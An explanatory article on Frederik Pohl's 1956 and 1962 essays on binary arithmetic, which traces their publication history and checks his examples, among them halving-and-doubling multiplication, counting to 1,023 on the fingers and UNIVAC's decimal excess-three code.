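# Frederik Pohl's nonfiction on computing and numbers, including Digits and Dastards

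## What did Pohl write about numbers and computers?

Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) was an American science fiction writer, magazine editor and literary agent. He wrote two short essays on binary, the notation that uses only the digits 0 and 1 and in which digital computers do arithmetic. In "How to Count on Your Fingers" (1956), he told readers they could learn to add, multiply and keep a running count in binary, and would benefit from doing so. In "On Binary Digits and Human Habits" (1962), he proposed ways of saying binary numbers aloud. Ballantine Books included both essays in *Digits and Dastards*, a 1966 paperback collection of his stories.

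Pohl came to mathematics as an amateur. He left school in Brooklyn in his senior year, according to the biographical entry *Pohl, Frederik 1919–*. His first published piece, a poem, appeared in the magazine *Amazing* in October 1937, when he was seventeen, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik*. At twenty he was editing pulp magazines. After the war he worked in the book department of the company behind *Popular Science* and ran a literary agency whose clients included Isaac Asimov, Fritz Leiber and John Wyndham, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frederik Pohl dies at 93; science fiction writer, editor and agent* (2013). His reputation as a writer began with *The Space Merchants*, a satire on advertising that he wrote with C. M. Kornbluth. For most of the 1960s he edited *Galaxy* and *If*, two leading science fiction magazines. His friend Lester del Rey, who chose and introduced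 the stories in *The Best of Frederik Pohl* (1975), noted that Pohl was then the only person to have won the Hugo, science fiction's best-known award, for both writing and editing.

### The book and where its essays came from

*Digits and Dastards* was published in June 1966 as a 192-page paperback priced at fifty cents. Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* lists its contents as an introduction, six stories from magazines of 1955 to 1964, and the two essays at the back. Dennis Dobson published a hardcover in London in 1968, Ballantine reprinted the paperback in 1970, and Corgi published a British paperback in 1971. The book then went out of print and has no digital edition. Library of Babble's *Science Fiction and Nonfiction from Frederik Pohl* (2011) calls the essays almost more intriguing than the stories and says that fourth-grade arithmetic is enough to follow them.

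In the introduction to *Digits and Dastards*, Pohl explained why he had included two pieces on mathematics in a book of science fiction. He wrote that people commonly claimed the genre teaches science, draws the young into scientific careers and predicts technology. He granted all three claims but added that "they aren't talking about me". He admitted, though, that he had long wanted to teach something to somebody, and said that was why he wrote the essays.

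Pohl's interest in binary numbers began with a conversation over cocktails among five science fiction writers at the house of the writer Fletcher Pratt in Highlands, New Jersey. One person mentioned binary numbers, another wondered what a binary fraction would look like, and a third asked about decimal places. None of the five knew the answers. Pohl set out to find them and, by his own account, became addicted to number theory, the study of whole numbers, and especially to binary arithmetic and the search for theorems about primes. A year or two later he realized that he could answer most of the questions and that many other people could not. In 1966 he dated the conversation to "some ten years ago", but it can hardly have been later than 1955, because the essay appeared in September 1956.

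The essay first ran in *Science Fiction Stories*, a 35-cent digest that Robert Lowndes edited. Ten years later, Pohl recalled that it brought in a huge amount of mail, more, he thought, than anything else he had written. The essay outlasted most magazine articles. Author Wars' bibliography page, *How to Count on Your Fingers*, lists seven printings between 1956 and 1977.

The earliest reprint was in *Coming Attractions* (1957), a nonfiction anthology from the small publisher Gnome Press. Its editor, Martin Greenberg, took about half the articles from old issues of *Astounding*. The articles alongside Pohl's give an idea of the tone: the linguist Charles Hockett wrote on how to learn Martian, L. Sprague de Camp on language for time travelers, and Kornbluth on time travel and the law. Dwight Wayne Batteau, a Harvard engineer whose course was nicknamed "Applied Science Fiction", wrote the introduction.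 He had founded a discussion society with an officer of the university's computation laboratory. According to the Gnome Press history *59. Coming Attractions*, Greenberg printed 5,000 copies on cheap pulp paper, and nobody has reprinted the anthology since.

After *Digits and Dastards*, the essay was reprinted in *The Best of Frederik Pohl*, as the only nonfiction piece alongside eighteen stories. Del Rey included it as a sample of Pohl's science writing. He thought everyone ought to master binary arithmetic "in this day of computers", and regretted that most people still used decimal.

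### A text that changed after 1956

Readers now find the essay in its 1975 version, which is not quite what Lowndes printed. In it, Pohl suggests finger-counting the cars ahead in a tunnel jam or "the number of hits against a Met pitcher". The New York Mets played their first season in 1962, so somebody, presumably Pohl, changed at least that sentence after the first two printings. The 1975 copyright page credits the magazine of September 1956 but has no note of a revision.

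Pohl probably made the change for *Digits and Dastards*, since a joke about how often batters hit the Mets' pitchers suits 1966 far better than 1975. The Mets lost 120 games in their first year and kept losing heavily through the mid-1960s, but they won the World Series in 1969. It is hard to tell how much else Pohl changed. He kept 1956 as his example of a decimal number, which suggests he revised lightly. Even so, a remark about computers in the 1975 text is not firm evidence of what he thought in 1956 unless it also appears in one of the two early printings.

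The copy that circulates online is an uncorrected scan that adds its own errors. Pohl's surname sometimes appears as "Pohi" or "Poll", and one power of ten has been replaced by punctuation marks. The worked examples are more trustworthy than the prose around them, because a misread digit would usually make the sum wrong. For instance, when Pohl breaks 8091 into powers of two, the column still adds up to 8091.

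### The second essay and its neighbor

"On Binary Digits and Human Habits" appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in December 1962, when Pohl was editing a competing magazine, *Galaxy*. The magazine index *Stories (by date)* from *Fantasy & Science Fiction* describes the essay as about a proposed "language" of binary numbers, and the Library of Babble reviewer counted several such languages.

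Isaac Asimov's monthly science column, "One, Ten, Buckle My Shoe", ran directly before Pohl's piece in the issue and was also about binary. Its title plays on the fact that two is written as 10 in binary. Pohl had been Asimov's agent and, according to del Rey, introduced him to the Doubleday editor who gave him his first book contract. The issue's editor, Avram Davidson, may have enjoyed the pairing. He reviewed Clifton Fadiman's anthology *The Mathematical Magpie* a few pages later, and the cover showed a binary star, according to Author Wars' *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, December 1962*.

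This essay was reprinted less than the other. FantLab's *Все издания произведения «On Binary Digits and Human Habits»*, a Russian bibliography, lists it in *Venture Science Fiction* for September 1963, and it then appeared in *Digits and Dastards*. Del Rey did not choose it for the 1975 collection. The last printing listed in Author Wars' *On Binary Digits and Human Habits* is the 1971 Corgi paperback, which is why readers today can hardly find this essay, though the 1956 one is easy to find.

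### Places, binary and bits

Both essays rest on positional notation, the ordinary practice of letting a digit's value depend on where it stands. Pohl's example in the first is 1956. Nobody reads that as a one, a nine, a five and a six. It is shorthand for a sum:

1 × 10³ + 9 × 10² + 5 × 10¹ + 6 × 10⁰ = 1000 + 900 + 50 + 6

In decimal notation, each place is worth ten times the place to its right. The digits 0 to 9 are enough to fill any place, because ten units in one place make one unit in the place to its left.

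Nothing in the scheme depends on ten. In binary each place is worth twice the place to its right, so the places run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and upward, and two digits are enough. Pohl writes 87 this way as 1010111:

| Value of the place | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a power of two | 2⁶ | 2⁵ | 2⁴ | 2³ | 2² | 2¹ | 2⁰ |
| Digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amount added | 64 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

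The bottom row adds up to 87. You can find the digits by subtracting the largest power of two that fits, then trying each smaller power on the remainder. Sixty-four fits into 87 and leaves 23. Thirty-two does not fit into 23, so that place gets a 0. Sixteen fits and leaves 7. Eight does not fit, and the remaining 7 is 4 + 2 + 1.

Each whole number has exactly one binary form, apart from leading zeros. The places below 64 add up to only 63, so a number from 64 to 127 must have a 1 in the 64s place, and the same reasoning applies to every other place.

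The answer to the question from Fletcher Pratt's cocktail table is that the places to the right of the point in binary stand for a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Binary 0.101 is therefore a half plus an eighth, or five eighths. A tenth, which is simply 0.1 in decimal, never ends in binary. It begins 0.000110011 and repeats the block 0011 forever, much as a third repeats the digit 3 in decimal.

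People worked with doublings long before computers. The Mathematical Association of America's *The Colorful History of Binary Arithmetic* gives the example of English brewers and wine merchants, who used a binary system of measures from the thirteenth century. Two pints made a quart, two quarts a pottle and two pottles a gallon. An order for eleven pints is one gallon, no pottles, one quart and one pint. Writing those four amounts in a row gives 1011, which is eleven in binary.

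A bit is a single binary digit. According to the historian George Dyson, quoted in Brain Pickings' *From Francis Bacon to Hobbes to Turing* (2012), the statistician John Tukey coined the word as a contraction of "binary digit" shortly after he joined John von Neumann's computer project in November 1945. One bit can distinguish two cases, and every further bit doubles that number, so ten bits cover 1,024. In the first essay Pohl puts "bits" in quotation marks and uses the word for the dots and dashes of Morse code as well as for binary digits, perhaps because it was still trade jargon to readers of a science fiction magazine. He also puns on "digits": once a raised finger counts as 1 and a folded finger as 0, he points out, the fingers really are digits. The title of the 1966 book keeps the word.

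### UNIVAC

In the 1956 essay, Pohl names the computer UNIVAC, the Universal Automatic Computer. Remington Rand, a maker of office machines, sold it to government agencies and large companies, and the Census Bureau took the first in 1951. Most Americans heard of it on election night in November 1952, when CBS used one to forecast the presidential result. The forecast, based on a small share of the returns, was a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. CBS withheld it for hours because the polls had pointed to a close race, then had to admit this on air when Eisenhower won by a landslide.

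After that, the name UNIVAC could stand for computers in general, and Pohl uses it that way. He says the simplicity of binary arithmetic makes it "uniquely right for UNIVAC", although UNIVAC stored each decimal digit separately, as a small group of bits. UNIVAC is also his example of a machine that can take over dull work because it can't get bored. Writers for a general audience also expected readers to recognize the name. In 1958 *Harper's* published Louis Salomon's "Univac to Univac", which Baker (1963) reprinted in *A Stress Analysis of a Strapless Evening Gown*, an anthology of scientific humor.

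### Other nonfiction

Much of Pohl's other nonfiction covered different subjects. He published a biography of the emperor Tiberius in 1960 under the name Ernst Mason, a handbook of practical politics in 1971, a memoir in 1978 and, with Asimov, a book on the environment in 1991.

Pohl touches on computing in the afterword he wrote in 1974 for *The Best of Frederik Pohl*, where he explains the origins of "Day Million" (1966), a story in which people make do with recorded copies of one another. He says he first thought of using such copies in fiction when he heard of "Turing's Paradox". He doesn't explain the phrase, but it most likely refers to the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a questioner has to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers alone.

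## How does Pohl's binary arithmetic work, and is it correct?

The worked examples in the 1956 essay are correct. But Pohl makes one false claim about decimal numbers, and his comparison of binary with ordinary arithmetic leaves out the time it takes to convert numbers into binary and back.

### Three ways to multiply 87 by 93

To multiply 87 by 93, most people learn at school to multiply 87 by 3 (261) and by 90 (7830), then add the results to get 8091. This takes four facts from the multiplication table (7 × 3, 8 × 3, 7 × 9 and 8 × 9) and some carrying.

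Halving and doubling, which Pohl calls Russian multiplication, requires no multiplication table beyond the two-times table. You write the two numbers side by side, then repeatedly halve the left one, ignoring remainders, until you reach 1, doubling the right one each time. You then cross out every row where the left number is even and add the remaining numbers on the right to get the product.

| Halve | Double | |
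|---:|---:|---|
| 87 | 93 | keep |
| 43 | 186 | keep |
| 21 | 372 | keep |
| 10 | 744 | strike out |
| 5 | 1488 | keep |
| 2 | 2976 | strike out |
| 1 | 5952 | keep |

With 744 and 2976 gone, the right-hand column is 93 + 186 + 372 + 1488 + 5952, which is 8091.

Each row replaces one multiplication with another. When the left number is even, the two products are equal, as with 10 × 744 and 5 × 1488, so the old row can be discarded. When the left number is odd, halving it leaves a remainder. Eighty-seven is twice 43 plus 1, so 87 × 93 is 43 × 186 plus 93. Ignoring the remainder drops that 93, and keeping the row adds it back at the end.

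The left-hand column also turns 87 into binary. If you write 1 beside each odd number and 0 beside each even one, then read from the bottom up, you get 1010111. This works because the last binary digit of a number is its remainder on division by two, and halving removes that digit and exposes the next. The Math Doctors' *Russian Peasant Multiplication* describes the method as converting a number to binary and multiplying by it at the same time. The odd rows mark the 1s of 87, and the right-hand column holds 93 multiplied by each power of two, so adding the right-hand numbers in the odd rows gives 93 × (64 + 16 + 4 + 2 + 1), or 93 × 87.

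In binary, the same calculation works like school multiplication but is easier, because every binary digit of 87 is 0 or 1. Each row is therefore either a copy of 93, moved some places to the left, or zero.

| Multiply 93 by | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1011101 | 93 |
| 2 | 10111010 | 186 |
| 4 | 101110100 | 372 |
| 16 | 10111010000 | 1488 |
| 64 | 1011101000000 | 5952 |
| Total | 1111110011011 | 8091 |

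The addition is now the hard part. The 16s column has four 1s plus a carry from the right, which makes five, or 101 in binary, so you write 1 and carry two. Adding the rows two at a time is easier, because then no column comes to more than three.

Kolpas, in *Russian Multiplication, Microprocessors, and Leibniz* (2018), matches these steps to the basic routine by which a microprocessor multiplies. The processor checks the last bit of one number and, if it is 1, adds the other number to a running total. It then halves the first number by shifting it one place right, doubles the second by shifting it one place left, and repeats. Pohl was therefore right that people could do by hand what a binary machine does. According to Plane, in *La duplication*, machines turned to faster methods for long calculations towards the end of the twentieth century.

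### How Russian is Russian multiplication?

There is little evidence that Russian peasants multiplied this way. The chapter *Mathematical Recreations* in an American textbook, *Special Topics in Theoretical Arithmetic*, reports the story and adds that it was "possibly without much justification". The textbook's author, who first published on the method in 1912, had learned of it from two American teachers.

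Newspapers were less careful. *A Russian Curiosity*, published in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald in 1924, said that in parts of Russia nobody knew the multiplication table beyond "twice times" and that peasants got by with halving and doubling. It worked through 57 × 89 correctly, then commented that learning the table seemed less remarkable than acquiring such an elaborate method.

Later writers have mostly guessed at the origin of the method's Russian name. Plane says that the French spoke of multiplying *à la russe* in the early twentieth century because Russians still used and taught the method. Cut the Knot's *Peasant Multiplication* says the name's origin is unclear and suggests that it came from a translated Russian book. Kolpas quotes Sebastian Hayes, who thought the name stuck because Russia had by far the largest share of illiterate peasants in Europe. The method is also called Ethiopian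 multiplication, and Kolpas retells a story from a 1966 book on number theory about an Austrian colonel buying seven bulls at 22 dollars each in a remote Ethiopian village, where the local priest worked out the bill by halving and doubling.

At least one Russian mathematician taught Russian peasant multiplication. The University of Bath's *Siberian/Russian Peasant Multiplication* gives a first-hand account of learning the method in about 1958 from Abram Besicovitch, who had trained in St Petersburg and taught at Cambridge. This account doesn't show whether Russian villagers used it.

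The Egyptian evidence is much better because it is written. The Rhind papyrus, which the scribe Ahmes copied in about 1550 BC, sets out how to multiply by doubling, as the historian Annette Imhausen points out in Twig's *Ancient Egypt*. MacTutor's *Mathematics in Egyptian Papyri* illustrates the method with 41 × 59. Repeatedly doubling 59 gives the list 59, 118, 236, 472, 944 and 1888, which is written alongside 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Subtracting 32, then 8, then 1 from 41 leaves zero, so those three powers of two make up 41. The doubled numbers beside them are 1888, 472 and 59, which add up to 2419.

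This is almost Pohl's method. The Egyptians had to search for the rows to add, whereas halving identifies them by which numbers are odd. Neither method requires binary or any other particular notation, though *Special Topics in Theoretical Arithmetic* warns that in odd bases the last digit no longer shows whether a number is odd. In base seven, 23 means two sevens and a three, or seventeen.

### Counting to 1,023 on ten fingers

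The essay takes its title from a way of counting in which each finger is a binary place, raised for 1 and folded for 0. Pohl has the reader start with both fists closed and the backs of the hands up. The right little finger is worth 1, and each finger to its left is worth twice the one before, so the fingers are in the same order as the digits of a written binary number.

| | Little | Ring | Middle | Index | Thumb | Thumb | Index | Middle | Ring | Little |
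|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | left | left | left | left | left | right | right | right | right | right |
| Value | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 626 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows Pohl's example, a count of 626 paces. The raised fingers are worth 512 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 2. He writes the number as 10011,10010, with the comma marking the gap between the hands. All ten fingers raised make 1,023.

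You count one more by raising the lowest folded finger and folding every finger below it. O'Reilly's *Hack #40. Count to a Million on Your Fingers* uses the step from 19 to 20 as its example. In Pohl's arrangement, 19 is shown with the right thumb, ring finger and little finger raised. The lowest folded finger is the middle one, so you raise it and fold the ring and little fingers, which leaves 16 + 4.

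Every other count moves only the little finger. Counting from 0 to 1,023 takes an average of just under two finger movements per count, although the step from 511 to 512 moves all ten fingers.

You can add larger numbers by starting the same rule at a later finger. To add 16 to 626, you start at the right thumb. It is already up, so you fold it and carry to the left thumb. The left thumb and index finger are also up, so you fold both and raise the left middle finger. The hands now show 512 + 128 + 2, or 642.

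Pohl's layout is awkward for many people because they can't move their ring and little fingers separately, and those are the two fingers that move most often in his system. In 2025, a reader of Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, had the same problem with another finger-counting system, complaining that lowering the right little finger pulled the ring finger down as well. O'Reilly's version is easier on the hand because it starts with the thumb.

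People do use binary finger counting. In *cctalk Digest, Vol 76, Issue 29* (2021), mark, a former symphony orchestra string bass player, describes using it to count bars of rest so he knew when to come back in. More than forty years later, he could still count quickly to 31 on either hand, but said higher numbers slowed him down a bit.

### The wallboard problem

Pohl's practical example is a builder who has 650 square feet of wall to cover and 13 wallboard panels of 32 square feet each, and wants to know how many more panels he needs.

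In decimal, the 13 panels cover 13 × 32 = 416 square feet, which leaves 234. Dividing that by 32 gives a little over seven, so he has to buy eight.

On the fingers, 650 is 10100,01010. The left thumb is worth 32, the number of square feet in one panel, so the left hand counts whole panels. It shows 10100, or 20, and the right hand shows 01010, or 10, the square feet left over. Subtracting the 13 panels already available from 20 leaves seven, and the ten leftover square feet require one more, so the answer is again eight.

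This is neat, but it works only because the panel's area is a power of two. A standard four-by-eight-foot sheet of wallboard covers 32 square feet. A four-by-nine sheet covers 36, which is not a power of two, so the same hand method would not work.

Pohl also doesn't count converting to binary as part of the work. To put 650 on your fingers, you first have to convert it, usually by halving it repeatedly: 650, 325, 162, 81, 40, 20 and so on. Five halvings are the same as dividing by 32, which is why 20 appears in the list. By the time you finish converting, you have already done the only awkward part of the problem.

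### Subtracting by swapping digits

Pohl noticed an easy way to subtract any smaller number from 1,023. You put the number on your fingers, then fold every raised finger and raise every folded one. For 626, this turns 10011,10010 into 01100,01101. That is 256 + 128 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 397, which equals 1,023 − 626.

The method works because 1,023 in binary is ten 1s. In each place you subtract either 0 from 1, which leaves 1, or 1 from 1, which leaves 0, so you never borrow. The same is true for any binary number made up only of 1s. For example, subtracting 87 from 127, which is seven 1s, turns 1010111 into 0101000, or 40.

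Pohl then wrongly claims that decimal has no such cases. The decimal equivalent of a row of 1s is a row of 9s. We can take 626 from 999 by subtracting each digit from 9 (9 − 6 = 3, 9 − 2 = 7, 9 − 6 = 3), which gives 373. We never have to borrow, because no digit is larger than 9. Mathematicians call the result a complement, and *Mathematical Recreations* notes that the theory works in any base.

Complements let you subtract by adding. In the builder's earlier problem, 650 − 416, the complement of 416 is 999 − 416 = 583. Adding that to 650 gives 1233, and dropping the leading 1 and adding 1 to what remains gives 234. This works because adding the complement makes the total 999 too large, and dropping the leading 1 subtracts 1000, so adding 1 back corrects the total. Office workers subtracted this way on the Comptometer, a keyboard adding machine, long before Pohl wrote.

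Subtracting 416 from 650 works the same way in binary on ten fingers. The complement of 416 is 607, and 650 + 607 is 1257. Ten fingers can't show the 1024, so it drops out and leaves 233, and adding 1 gives 234.

Pohl would have been right if he had claimed only that complements are easier to find in binary. Finding one in decimal takes a little subtraction, but in binary you only change each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0. Some decimal computers shared this advantage because they stored their digits in a binary code that allowed the same swap.

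### An adding machine with ten levers

Pohl also describes an adding machine made of ten levers, each of which can be up or down. It can hold any number up to 1,023, just as ten fingers can, but you can put it down and use your hands for something else.

But the levers don't add by themselves. If the machine shows 511, with nine levers up, and you want to add 1, you have to lower all nine and raise the tenth. In the machine Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s, a mechanism moved the next wheel on by one whenever a wheel passed from 9 to 0. To do the same in binary, Pohl's device would need links that moved the next lever whenever a lever went from up to down. Without them, it is closer to an abacus, which also stores a number while its user does the carrying.

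### What does it save?

Pohl leaves out conversion when he compares binary with decimal. His readers had prices, measurements and bills in decimal, so conversion is most of the work for them. The comparison would be fair for someone who received numbers in binary and could leave the answers that way.

The earlier example, 87 × 93, takes more work in binary than by the school method, which needs four multiplication facts and one addition. In binary, you halve 87 six times to get its digits, do the same for 93, and add five rows of 0s and 1s. The result, 1111110011011, is hard to read or say aloud, and to convert it back to decimal you add ten powers of two, from 4096 down to 1. An 1872 dictionary of mathematics that Kolpas quotes called binary arithmetic "rather curious than useful", which is about right for multiplying decimal numbers on paper.

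Halving and doubling is better because it converts only one of the two numbers and gives the answer in decimal. Cut the Knot advises halving the smaller number to shorten the work. For example, 18 × 85 takes five rows if you halve 18 and seven if you halve 85. The method is still slower than the school method for anyone who knows the multiplication table, so it mainly helps people who don't.

Besicovitch taught his student another use for the method. The doubled column can hold anything you know how to double, including amounts in mixed units, which are a nuisance to multiply in the ordinary way. The University of Bath page gives the example of boiling eleven eggs one after another for 3 minutes 10 seconds each. Halving eleven gives 11, 5, 2 and 1, and the times beside them are 3:10, 6:20, 12:40 and 25:20. Striking out the row with the 2 and adding the rest gives 34 minutes 50 seconds. Plane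 does the same with old French money, pricing nine lengths of cloth at 1 livre 2 sols 8 deniers each, and gets 10 livres 4 sols from just two rows.

Finger counting has a stronger case than either, because the count starts at zero and nothing needs converting until the end. But another Hackaday reader, who in 2025 still remembered Pohl's essay for its method of counting to 1,023, pointed out that telling anyone else the result means adding up three-digit numbers. For 626 paces, that is one sum at the end of the walk, 512 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 2. The bass player could skip the sum if he knew which fingers would be up when his part came in.

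Pohl's finger counting would have suited the English wine measures especially well, because each measure is double the one before. The MAA article's full list starts below the pint, with the gill and the chopin, and continues through the gallon, peck and firkin up to the tun. If the right little finger stands for a gill, the left little finger stands for a kilderkin, and ten fingers can show any whole number of gills up to one short of a barrel. A merchant could call out an order by naming the measure for each raised finger, without any conversion.

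## Did computers make people change to binary, as Pohl expected?

People did not change to binary. They still count, set prices and keep accounts in decimal, and few besides programmers and engineers regularly use anything else. Pohl expected them to change, and in the 1956 essay he wrote that the changeover had already begun. People were translating the world's records into binary for computers, a job of perhaps millions of man-years. They might object that binary numbers were long and strange, but he thought the computers' "silent vote" for binary counted for more.

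Computers' use of binary would affect ordinary people only if users had to enter numbers in binary. UNIVAC, the computer Pohl named, accepted, calculated and printed numbers in decimal.

### How UNIVAC stored a number

UNIVAC stored each decimal digit separately, as a group of electrical pulses, with 1 for a pulse and 0 for no pulse. Remington Rand's *Programming for the UNIVAC Fac-Tronic System* (1953), a manual for customers' programmers, calls the code "excess-three" because the machine added three to each digit before writing it in binary. Zero was 0011 and nine was 1100. The number 25 was 0101 1000, which is binary for five and eight, but in true binary 25 is 11001.

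The added three made complements easy. Here is what happens to 626 when every bit is swapped:

| Decimal digit | 6 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plus three | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| As stored | 1001 | 0101 | 1001 |
| Bits swapped | 0110 | 1010 | 0110 |
| Value of the swapped bits | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Minus three | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The result, 373, equals 999 − 626. This is the decimal shortcut that Pohl said did not exist. Swapping the 0s and 1s in a four-bit number subtracts it from 15. A digit *d* is stored as *d* + 3, so the swap gives 15 − (*d* + 3), or 12 − *d*, which is the code for 9 − *d*. UNIVAC subtracted by adding these complements, much as office workers did on the Comptometer.

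The code also made carrying work. The sum of two stored digits was six too high. It therefore reached sixteen and overflowed its four bits exactly when the digits themselves added up to ten or more. For 8 + 7, the machine added 1011 and 1010, carried 1 and kept 0101. The overflow removed the extra six, so the machine added three to get 1000, the code for 5. When nothing carried, the sum was three too high for the code, so the machine subtracted three.

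UNIVAC's multiplication was also closer to the school method than to halving and doubling. *The UNIVAC system* (1951), by the machine's designers Eckert, Weiner and colleagues, explains that the machine first tripled the number it was multiplying, then took the digits of the other number one at a time from the right. To multiply 93 by 87, it first stored 279. For the 7, it added 279 twice and 93 once, making 651. For the 8, it added 279 twice and 93 twice, one place over, making 7440. The total is 8091.

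Pohl's mistake about UNIVAC's arithmetic is easy to understand. Remington Rand told programmers in its own manual that UNIVAC "uses the binary system of notation" and taught them binary place values before introducing the added three. It also sold a true binary machine under the name Univac Scientific. Pohl was right about the hardware, since the pulses inside UNIVAC did have only two states.

### Translating the records

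Pohl was right that organizations were moving their records into a form that computers could read, but no one had to know binary to do it. A typist pressed the 8 key on UNIVAC's keyboard unit, the Unityper, which recorded the code for 8 on magnetic tape. For output, the Uniprinter read the tape and typed ordinary characters.

A third device copied existing punched cards onto tape. Eckert and colleagues report that in its acceptance test for the Census Bureau, it filled more than 15 reels in ten hours, with 9,700 cards to a reel. That is about 240 cards a minute. At that rate, one converter running day and night could have copied a card for each of the 151 million Americans in the 1950 census in a little over fourteen months. Punching the cards took far more labor, but clerks had punched census cards in decimal since 1890 and would have done so whatever notation the computer used.

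### Decimal and binary machines

Many computers of the 1950s were decimal. *Numerical System*, a chapter from a US Army survey of the period, lists ten models that worked with ten-digit decimal numbers, including ENIAC and the IBM 650, the best-selling computer of the decade. Others were binary, such as MIT's Whirlwind, which used 16-bit numbers, and the RAND Corporation's JOHNNIAC, which used 40-bit numbers.

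The choice between binary and decimal depended partly on the work. An insurance company's computer read many numbers and did little with each. UNIVAC could pick out the policies that needed attention from a master file at about 70,000 an hour. A binary machine would have had to convert the numbers to binary on input and back to decimal on output. The simplest way to convert a binary number to decimal is to divide by ten once for each digit. At UNIVAC's speeds, converting an eleven-digit total this way would have taken about eighty times as long as the addition that produced it. According to doc.surf's *decimal computer*, cheap decimal machines were practical for bookkeeping because they avoided these conversions.

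Binary suited scientific problems, which often had few numbers to convert and a great deal of calculation. It also needed less storage. UNIVAC's eleven-digit numbers took 44 bits, not counting the extra pulses for letters and checking, while true binary would have needed 37. Even so, some scientific machines were decimal. *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* lists one, Harvard's ADEC, at the Navy's proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia.

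Binary did become standard inside computers, but later than Pohl thought. IBM announced its System/360 line of binary computers in 1964, and decimal machines remained common into the 1970s. By then computers converted between binary and decimal so quickly that users had no reason to notice.

### Long numbers, commas and "dit-dah"

Pohl knew that people would find binary numbers long. His example, 1372866, has seven decimal digits but needs 21 bits. His first remedy was a comma after every five bits, counting from the right:

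1,01001,11100,10110,00010

Five bits also fit on one hand in his finger counting, so a reader could copy a number onto the fingers one hand at a time. The commas help readers keep their place, but they don't make the number shorter, and the groups have no names. A reader sees the 372 in the decimal number 1,372,866 as "three hundred seventy-two", but few people would see 11100 as twenty-eight without working it out.

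To say binary numbers aloud, Pohl borrowed "dit" and "dah", radio operators' words for the short and long signals in Morse code. He used "dit" for 1 and "dah" for 0, so 87, or 10,10111 in binary, becomes "dit-dah, dit-dah-dit-dit-dit".

Saying a binary number in dits and dahs is less long-winded than it looks. The number 1372866 takes 21 syllables this way, compared with 18 for "one million three hundred seventy-two thousand eight hundred sixty-six". But reading out its seven decimal digits takes only eight. Dits and dahs are also harder to remember, because the listener hears 21 sounds of just two kinds.

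### Is binary faster than Morse?

Pohl also compared his notation with Morse. Sending 8091 takes 20 signals in Morse, which uses five for every digit, and 13 in binary. The comparison is correct but understates his case, because Morse signals differ in length.

In standard timing, a dah lasts as long as three dits. The gap between signals within a character is one dit long, and the gap between characters is three. The four digits of 8091 take 15, 19, 17 and 17 dits, and the three gaps between them add 9, for a total of 77 dits. In Pohl's notation the number is 111,11100,11011, which has ten dits and three dahs. The signals take 19 dits, the ten ordinary gaps add 10, and the two longer gaps at the commas add 6, for a total of 35 dits.

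Morse is slow here because it uses five signals, each short or long, for every digit. Five such signals can make 32 patterns, but only ten are needed. About 3.3 bits per digit would be enough, since 2 to the power 3.3 is roughly ten.

The number 8091 is also a favorable example for binary. Its binary form has far more 1s than 0s, and Pohl gave 1 the short signal. Its decimal form contains 0, 9 and 1, the three slowest digits in Morse. The fastest is 5, which is five dits. Sending 5555 takes 45 dit lengths in Morse and 39 in Pohl's binary, so binary is still slightly faster.

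Radio operators also saved time by shortening the digits. When both sides know a number is coming, an operator can send the letter T (a single dah) for 0, A for 1, D for 8 and N for 9.

| How 8091 is sent | Signals | Length in dits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full Morse digits | 20 | 77 |
| Pohl's binary | 13 | 35 |
| Shortened Morse digits | 8 | 29 |

With these abbreviations decimal is faster than binary for Pohl's own example, and nobody has to convert anything.

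### The 1962 essay and spoken binary

Pohl returned to the problem of speech in the 1962 essay, which ran to twelve magazine pages. Neither the magazine's index nor the review at Library of Babble gives any words from the languages he proposed, so they don't show how the languages worked or whether he kept "dit" and "dah".

Any spoken binary that improves on dits and dahs has to put more than one bit into a syllable. Eight different syllables would cover every group of three bits, from 000 to 111, and would cut 1372866 from 21 syllables to seven. Sixteen would cover every group of four bits and cut it to six. But people would have more words to learn, and the words would have to sound different enough to be told apart on a bad telephone line.

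Pohl may have used such words again in *The Coming of the Quantum Cats*, a novel about travel between parallel versions of the United States, but the evidence is one reader's memory. In *Bibbity-bee Bitey Bibbity-bee* (2015), a discussion on the website MetaFilter about how to pronounce hexadecimal numbers, a user called Mogur recalled a character in the book who would arrive in "totter-pole" minutes. Mogur credited the novel to Poul Anderson, but it is Pohl's. Uchronia's *The Coming of the Quantum Cats* records that it was serialized in *Analog* from January to April 1986 and published as a book the same year. Mogur also thought the numbers were hexadecimal, which may be another mistake. The phrase alone doesn't show what number it stood for or whether it came from the essay.

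No spoken form of binary has caught on. People still ask how to say the binary number 10, sometimes because of the joke that there are 10 kinds of people, those who understand binary and those who don't. In *I saw a joke on a bumper sticker*, one answer is "one-oh". In *How should 10 to be pronounced?*, symbolipoint asked a physics forum the same question, and the replies included "one zero" and "two in base two".

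### What programmers did instead

Programmers dealt with the length of binary numbers by writing them in a larger base. In hexadecimal, or base 16, each character stands for four bits, and the letters A to F represent the values ten to fifteen. In octal, or base 8, each digit stands for three bits. Because 8 and 16 are powers of two, you can convert binary to either base by splitting the bits into groups and looking up each group, with no arithmetic on the number as a whole.

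| Notation | 1372866 | Characters | Syllables, read one character at a time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Binary, with "dit" and "dah" | 101001111001011000010 | 21 | 21 |
| Octal | 5171302 | 7 | 9 |
| Decimal | 1372866 | 7 | 8 |
| Hexadecimal | 14F2C2 | 6 | 6 |

This takes Pohl's idea of grouping the bits one step further. He put commas between groups of five, while programmers replaced each of their groups with a single character. Doing that with groups of five would have needed 32 different characters.

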